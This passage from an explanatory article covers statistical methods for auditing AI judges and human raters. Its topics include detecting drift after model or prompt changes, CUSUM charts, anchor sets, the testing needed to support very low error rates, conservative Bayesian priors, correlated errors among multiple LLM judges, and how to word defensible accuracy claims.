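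Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If all the scores move but the order stays the same, the user can convert between the old and new scales. If the order changes, the user has to score the old proposals again. If the judge no longer distinguishes between proposals, the user shouldn't adopt that judge. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls to the judge, on a mix of sound, flawed and ordinary proposals, are enough to tell which change has happened.

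*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, compared five pairs of model versions. It reports that severity shifted in all five, in no consistent direction, and that agreement clearly rose in two and fell in two. Keeping the same version is safer but doesn't guarantee the same behavior. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a Claude model's behavior changed under an identifier that its provider describes as fixed. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed the same. The study advises researchers to record the date of each run and keep a set of test cases for comparison.

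Editing the judge's prompt changes the rater as well. *PromptOps* (2026) warns that a revision that fixes known failures can make the judge fail on cases it used to handle well. Small test sets make it hard to tell whether a revision has helped. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports six rounds of prompt changes for a judge of code quality, each tested on the same 54 labelled projects. The best round, which made the judge explain itself before giving a score, raised exact agreement by 9.3 points to 52%, a net gain of only five projects. Picking the best round also biases that gain upward.

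Human raters get tired and change their standards. An auditor can plan for tiredness because it depends on hours worked. Suppose a radiologist errs on 3% of scans in the first six hours of a shift and 6% after that. If the hospital moves from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts, the average error rate rises from 3.75% to 4.5%. An auditor who recorded the time of each checked scan can predict this increase. The prediction is optimistic because it assumes the twelfth hour is no worse than the eighth.

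A gradual change in standards is harder to predict. A marker may become stricter after a run of weak essays, or more lenient after complaints, without noticing. The only way to detect such a change is to keep checking a sample of the marker's work.

### Noticing that the error rate has doubled

Suppose an audit put a judge's error rate at 2%. If experts now check 200 random verdicts a month, they should expect to find four errors. A control chart plots the monthly count against a limit chosen in advance, and a count at or above the limit sets off an alarm.

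With a monthly limit of eight errors, a judge that errs on 2% of cases will cause a false alarm in about 5% of months. If its error rate doubles to 4%, the chance of an alarm is 55% in the first month and 80% within two months. Detecting the change takes about 360 checks on average.

A running score is usually quicker, because it doesn't wait for the end of the month:

1. The auditor starts the score at 1.
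2. For each error, the auditor multiplies the score by 2, because an error is twice as likely at a 4% error rate as at 2%.
3. For each right verdict, the auditor multiplies it by 0.98, which is 0.96/0.98.
4. If the score falls below 1, the auditor resets it to 1.
5. If it reaches 20, the auditor investigates.

Statisticians call this a CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, because they usually add logarithms instead of multiplying. It detects a doubling of the error rate from 2% to 4% after about 290 checks on average, and gives a false alarm about once in 3,300 checks. At ten checks each working day, that takes almost six weeks. An auditor who can't wait that long has to check more cases each day or accept more false alarms.

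The score resembles the capital in the betting method for accepting a rater, except that it resets. Without the reset, a long run of good work would push the score so low that it would take many errors to raise it again. With the reset, a false alarm is certain to happen eventually, while the betting method limits the chance of ever having one.

These numbers are for the overall error rate. If only 10% of cases are bad, an auditor who wants to notice a false-pass rate doubling from 2% to 4% needs about 290 bad cases, which means about 2,900 random checks. A stratified audit that samples more of the judge's passes or fails can reduce the number of checks.

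Running an ordinary significance test after every check is a common but bad alternative. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated it on judges that hadn't changed, and 75% of the runs gave a false alarm.

### Finding out what changed

An alarm on a random sample shows that more verdicts are wrong, but not whether the judge or the cases have changed. Li tells these causes apart with anchors, a fixed set of cases that people have already labelled. The current judge regularly rescores a randomly chosen anchor, and a betting method tracks how far its scores have moved relative to the human labels. Because the anchors never change, any lasting shift must come from the judge.

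In tests with a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter prompt, it was right in 110 of 120 runs. A Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of the CUSUM chart, detected the change of model only 8% of the time when Li set it to the same tolerance for false alarms. The calculation for a doubled error rate therefore doesn't show that a chart would catch small shifts in a judge's scores.

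Anchors can't show that new cases have become harder, and a shift on the anchors may not carry over to ordinary cases, as happened with Gemma. Anchors also stop being a fair test if developers use them to tune the judge. Human raters remember cases, so their anchors have to be numerous, well disguised and replaced from time to time.

### Which old checks still count

A change may make an old verdict useless while leaving its reference answer as good as ever.

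| What has changed | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Only the share of good and bad cases | Reweight the old false-pass and false-fail rates |
| Only the shares of known groups, such as subjects or hours of a shift | Reweight the old error rate in each group |
| New kinds of case, or a new model writing the answers | Check a new sample |
| Selection by the rater's scores, or training on them | Check a new sample of the resulting answers |
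| A new version or prompt for an AI judge | Run it on the old cases and compare with the old reference answers |
| A human rater's standards | Check a new sample of recent verdicts |

Running a new judge on the old cases takes no expert time, and the ordinary formulas then give a bound on its error rate. The bound is valid only if the old cases still represent current ones and nobody used them to choose or tune the new judge.

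Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 180 of 200 checked answers were short and 20 were long, the same proportions as in the batch, and the judge made four errors on the short ones and two on the long ones, for an error rate of 3%. Next month half the answers are long. The reweighted estimate is 0.5 × 2.2% + 0.5 × 10%, or 6.1%. Each checked long answer now counts nine times as much as each short one, so the 200 checks give only about as much precision as 72 equally weighted ones. Reweighting could not have corrected the estimate if the old sample had contained no long answers.

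Afrin and Shihab show that exact weights give the right result if only the frequencies of the different kinds of case have changed and the judge treats each kind as it did before. Auditors rarely know the exact weights, and they must check some new cases to confirm that the judge's behavior hasn't changed. Even 30 new checks would usefully test a reweighted estimate. If the estimate is 6% and the experts find six errors in 30 cases, the auditor should discard the estimate and draw a full sample.

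## Claims of very low error rates

A hospital that wants software to clear normal scans without a radiologist may insist on fewer than one error in 10,000. The formula for a clean record gives the number of random checks this would take, all of them without an error:

| Claimed error rate | Clean checks needed | Expert time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
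| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 250,000 hours |

One expert working full time would need about 140 years to complete the checks in the last row. Allowing a single error raises the number of checks in the third row from 30,000 to about 47,000.

The reference answers also have to be more accurate than the rater. If experts are wrong on one case in 1,000, they will disagree with a perfect rater on about 30 of 30,000 cases, and these will look like the rater's errors. The experts can recheck the disagreements, but this won't reveal cases where they and an imperfect rater made the same mistake.

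### Relying on many verdicts at once

Suppose a rater has passed an audit of 59 checks with no errors, so its error rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence. A user relies on 20 of its verdicts, and a single error would spoil the work. At an error rate of 5%, the chance that 20 independent verdicts are all right is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the audit guarantees only that this chance is at least 36%, with the same 95% confidence.

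In general, n clean checks give a bound p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The guaranteed chance that the next m verdicts are all right is therefore

(1 − p)^m = 0.05^(m/n)

Raising the guaranteed chance that 20 verdicts are all correct to 95% takes 1,169 clean checks, about 20 times as many as for one verdict. After any number of clean checks, the guaranteed chance that the same number of further verdicts are all correct is only 5%.

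The guarantee is much more pessimistic than a forecast. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. After n clean results, this observer should put the chance that the next m are also clean at n/(n + m). After 59 clean checks, that gives a 75% chance that the next 20 verdicts are all clean, and a 50% chance for the next 59. The 75% averages over all possible error rates, while the guaranteed 36% assumes the worst rate within the bound.

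Both figures assume independent errors. If a rater with a 5% error rate gets each batch of 20 either all right or all wrong, 95% of its batches are clean. If it makes exactly one error in every batch, none are. A 5% error rate is therefore compatible with anywhere from 0% to 95% of batches being clean. Real errors tend to cluster, so clean batches are usually more common than independence predicts, and bad batches contain more errors.

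An auditor who wants to bound the share of batches that contain errors can sample whole batches instead of individual verdicts. If 59 random batches of 20 verdicts contain no errors, at most 5% of all batches contain any, even if errors within a batch depend on each other. This requires checking 1,180 verdicts, slightly more than the 1,169 needed if we assume errors are independent.

### Why testing alone runs out

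Aircraft engineers faced this problem because regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would run for an average of 114 years before one failed.

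Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap, because programmers find the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini explain that each later fault therefore takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious assessor relies mainly on the error-free running since the last fix. The same applies to a judge whose developer has just edited its prompt.

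The same arithmetic applies to any rater, but it doesn't always make the required testing impossible. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so to meet the standard it may fail on only about three inputs in a thousand trillion. Few people need a rater to be that accurate. Butler and Finelli also calculate that a system that receives one input a month, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only about 16 days of testing. They exclude such systems because their subject is real-time control, and they warn that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

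An AI judge is like that slow system. If a program can reliably supply the right answers, three million checks take three and a half days at a tenth of a second each, but if experts have to supply them, the checks still take 140 years. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a similar point about software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They say that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so claims are limited by trust in whatever decides which results are correct. They add that they never set a fixed numerical limit, although others had credited them with one. For a rater that only experts can check, their argument still holds at one error in a million, and usually at one in 10,000.

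When the evidence can't show that a system meets a requirement, the requirement can sometimes be relaxed. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, describe how this happened at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Later testing supported the weaker figure. A company can likewise accept a higher error rate from an AI judge if it has a good way to catch or repair the judge's mistakes.

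### Using earlier evidence

An auditor can include earlier evidence in a prior distribution, but a complete prior is hard to justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced for safety-critical software, the auditor states only a belief they can defend, such as being 90% sure that the error rate is at most 0.1%. The auditor then uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief.

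Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a theorem of this kind for claims about a bound. Suppose the auditor's prior probability that the error rate is at most ε is θ, and n independent checks then find no errors. For any p above ε, the auditor's probability that the error rate is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

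The worst case puts all of θ at exactly ε, where good raters are least likely to produce a clean record, and the remaining probability just above p, where raters that don't meet the claim are most likely to produce one.

With ε = 0.1%, these are the clean checks needed to be 95% sure of an error rate of at most 1%:

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most 0.1% | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
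| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

In the first row, 0.9 × 0.999^83 is 0.828 and 0.1 × 0.99^83 is 0.043, so the probability is 0.828/0.871, or 95%. The ordinary bound takes 299 checks. Zhao, Salako and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. Under the ordinary method, showing that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. A strong prior belief in a much safer car would reduce that to 69 million miles, and a weak one would raise it to 476 million.

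Prior evidence also strengthens claims about many verdicts at once. Using a related result from *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), the auditor in the first row can claim at least a 97% chance that the next 20 verdicts are all right. From the 83 clean checks alone, the auditor could guarantee only 49%. The worst prior for this claim differs from the worst prior for a bound, so the auditor has to redo the calculation for each type of claim.

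The 90% needs justification, which could come from a track record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight earlier judges that all met the 0.1% standard would give exactly 90%. But showing by ordinary testing that they met it would have taken 2,995 clean checks for each, or about 24,000 altogether, and the ninth judge has to resemble the other eight. Without those audits, the 90% is mostly opinion, but if they already exist, the method can save a lot of checking.

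The auditor also cannot use this prior to support a bound below the original belief of 0.1%, however many clean checks follow. Supporting a bound of 0.11% takes 7,465 clean checks, compared with 2,722 by the ordinary method.

A long record without failures can reduce confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, modelled an assessor who slightly doubted that test results were independent. As tests without failures accumulated, the assessor's worst-case confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero, because so many successes became evidence that the tests were too easy or the answer key was faulty.

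An auditor might be 90% sure that a rater's error rate is at most 0.1%, but allow a 1% chance that the rater is bad and the audit can't detect its errors. The auditor's confidence that the error rate is at most 1% then climbs to 98% after 500 checks that find no errors, but drops to 82% after 3,000 and 38% after 5,000. It drops because even a rater that errs on 0.1% of cases would rarely get through 5,000 checks without a detected error, while a broken audit would never detect one. The drop would be much smaller if the auditor thought the rater might never err, which is plausible for a short program but not for a person or a language model. Otherwise, the best remedy is to test the audit by slipping in some verdicts known to be wrong and seeing whether the experts catch them.

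### Combining several raters

Suppose three judges each pass 5% of bad answers, and a bad answer gets through only if all three pass it. If they err independently, 0.05³ of bad answers get through, or one in 8,000. This looks like a way to reach a very low error rate with few checks, since 59 checks on bad answers with no errors are enough to support a 5% rate for each judge.

Now suppose that a small share of bad answers fools every judge, and that each judge's overall false-pass rate is still 5%.

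| Bad answers that fool every judge | Get past three judges | Get past five judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125% | 0.00003% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 1.01% | 1.00% |

If one bad answer in 100 would fool any judge, the three judges together miss bad answers 80 times as often as multiplying their individual miss rates predicts, and adding two more judges makes almost no difference.

Judges can fail together without sharing a misconception because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, some inputs are harder than others. If each of three judges passes half of the hardest tenth of bad answers and none of the rest, each has a false-pass rate of 5%. All three will pass 0.1 × 0.5³, or 1.25%, of bad answers, even if their errors on any particular answer are independent.

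Experiments on programs and AI judges have found this kind of dependence. Butler and Finelli describe a test by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Taking the majority verdict cut the error rate from about 8% to 6.7%, but it would have cut it to about 2% if the errors had been independent.

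Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different providers and 0.40 for models from the same provider. Leading and weaker models shared far fewer errors, but a panel of 11 that mixed them was right 91.5% of the time, less often than a majority vote of the three leading judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

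When the claimed error rate is very low, testing the judges for independence is not a reliable way to justify multiplying their error rates. Butler and Finelli show that joint failures are then so rare that a feasible test may not contain any, whether or not the errors are independent. Confirming the rate of one in 8,000 directly would take about 24,000 checked bad answers without a joint failure. Combining judges may still be worthwhile, but the auditor should treat the panel as a single rater and bound the error rate of its final verdicts.

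Multiplication is safer when one of the raters may be perfect. Suppose a program checks the arithmetic in each answer, and the auditor is 99% sure it has no faults. An arithmetic mistake gets through only if the judge misses it and the program is faulty. If the judge misses 5% of such mistakes, the chance that one gets through is at most 5% × 1%, or 0.05%. Hard cases don't undermine this bound, because a program with no faults catches the arithmetic mistakes in those too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues discuss this use of a probability of perfection in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*. The evidence for the program has to be separate from the evidence for the judge, and the 0.05% covers only arithmetic mistakes.

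### Harder cases and inside knowledge

An auditor could try to establish a very low error rate by testing a rater on its hardest cases, much as engineers test a bridge with loads heavier than it will carry in use. If all the rater's errors fall in the hardest 1% of cases, 299 checks of those cases that find no errors show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 1% among them and one in 10,000 overall. This takes about a hundredth of the checks needed when sampling from all cases.

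The claim assumes that the rater makes no errors on the other 99% of cases. If it errs on one in 1,000 of them, its overall error rate could be 0.109%, about 11 times the claim. Littlewood and Strigini argue that overload tests work for structures because engineers know what stresses a structure and its response is smooth, and that software usually lacks both properties. AI judges lack them too, since a case that looks easy to an expert may contain wording that misleads the judge. Checking hard cases is still an efficient way to find reasons to reject a rater, and the estimate stays valid if these checks are combined with random checks of ordinary cases and the results are properly weighted.

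Knowing how a rater works can rule out some errors without any testing. Someone who reads a ten-line program that compares a number with an answer key may reasonably conclude that the program is correct. Littlewood and Strigini accept that proofs may eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but a proof can contain mistakes, and it covers a formal description that may not match the real world. For example, a proof that the program compares numbers correctly does not show that the answer key is right. Nobody can yet inspect a language model or a radiologist in this way. A radiologist's training, or a judge's results on similar work, is better treated as prior evidence.

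### Stating a claim that will stand up

Consider the claim "Our AI judge is 99.5% accurate." It doesn't say which error rate it refers to, on which cases, or how anyone found out. A defensible version would give the rate, the population, the sampling method, the number of checks, the errors found, the quality of the reference answers, the bound and the date:

> In October 2026, version 3 of our judge passed 40,000 answers to customers' billing questions. On 5 November we drew 400 of these passes at random and mixed them with answers that the judge had failed. An expert marked them all without seeing the judge's verdicts and called two of the 400 bad. We can be 95% confident that this expert would call at most 1.6% of the 40,000 passes bad. A second expert independently re-marked 100 of the 400 and disagreed with the first on one.

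The 99.5% is the share of checked passes that were right. It doesn't measure how many bad answers the judge catches or how many good ones it rejects. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records which combine false passes and false fails can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

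The longer version also shows that the weakest part of the claim is the evidence that the experts agree. One disagreement in 100 is consistent with the experts disagreeing on up to 4.7% of cases, well above the 1.6% bound, so the company should probably pay for more second readings before it checks more answers. A customer who plans to rely on 100 of the passed answers can also see that the claim gives little assurance, because if errors are independent, a 1.6% error rate leaves only about a 20% chance that all 100 are good.
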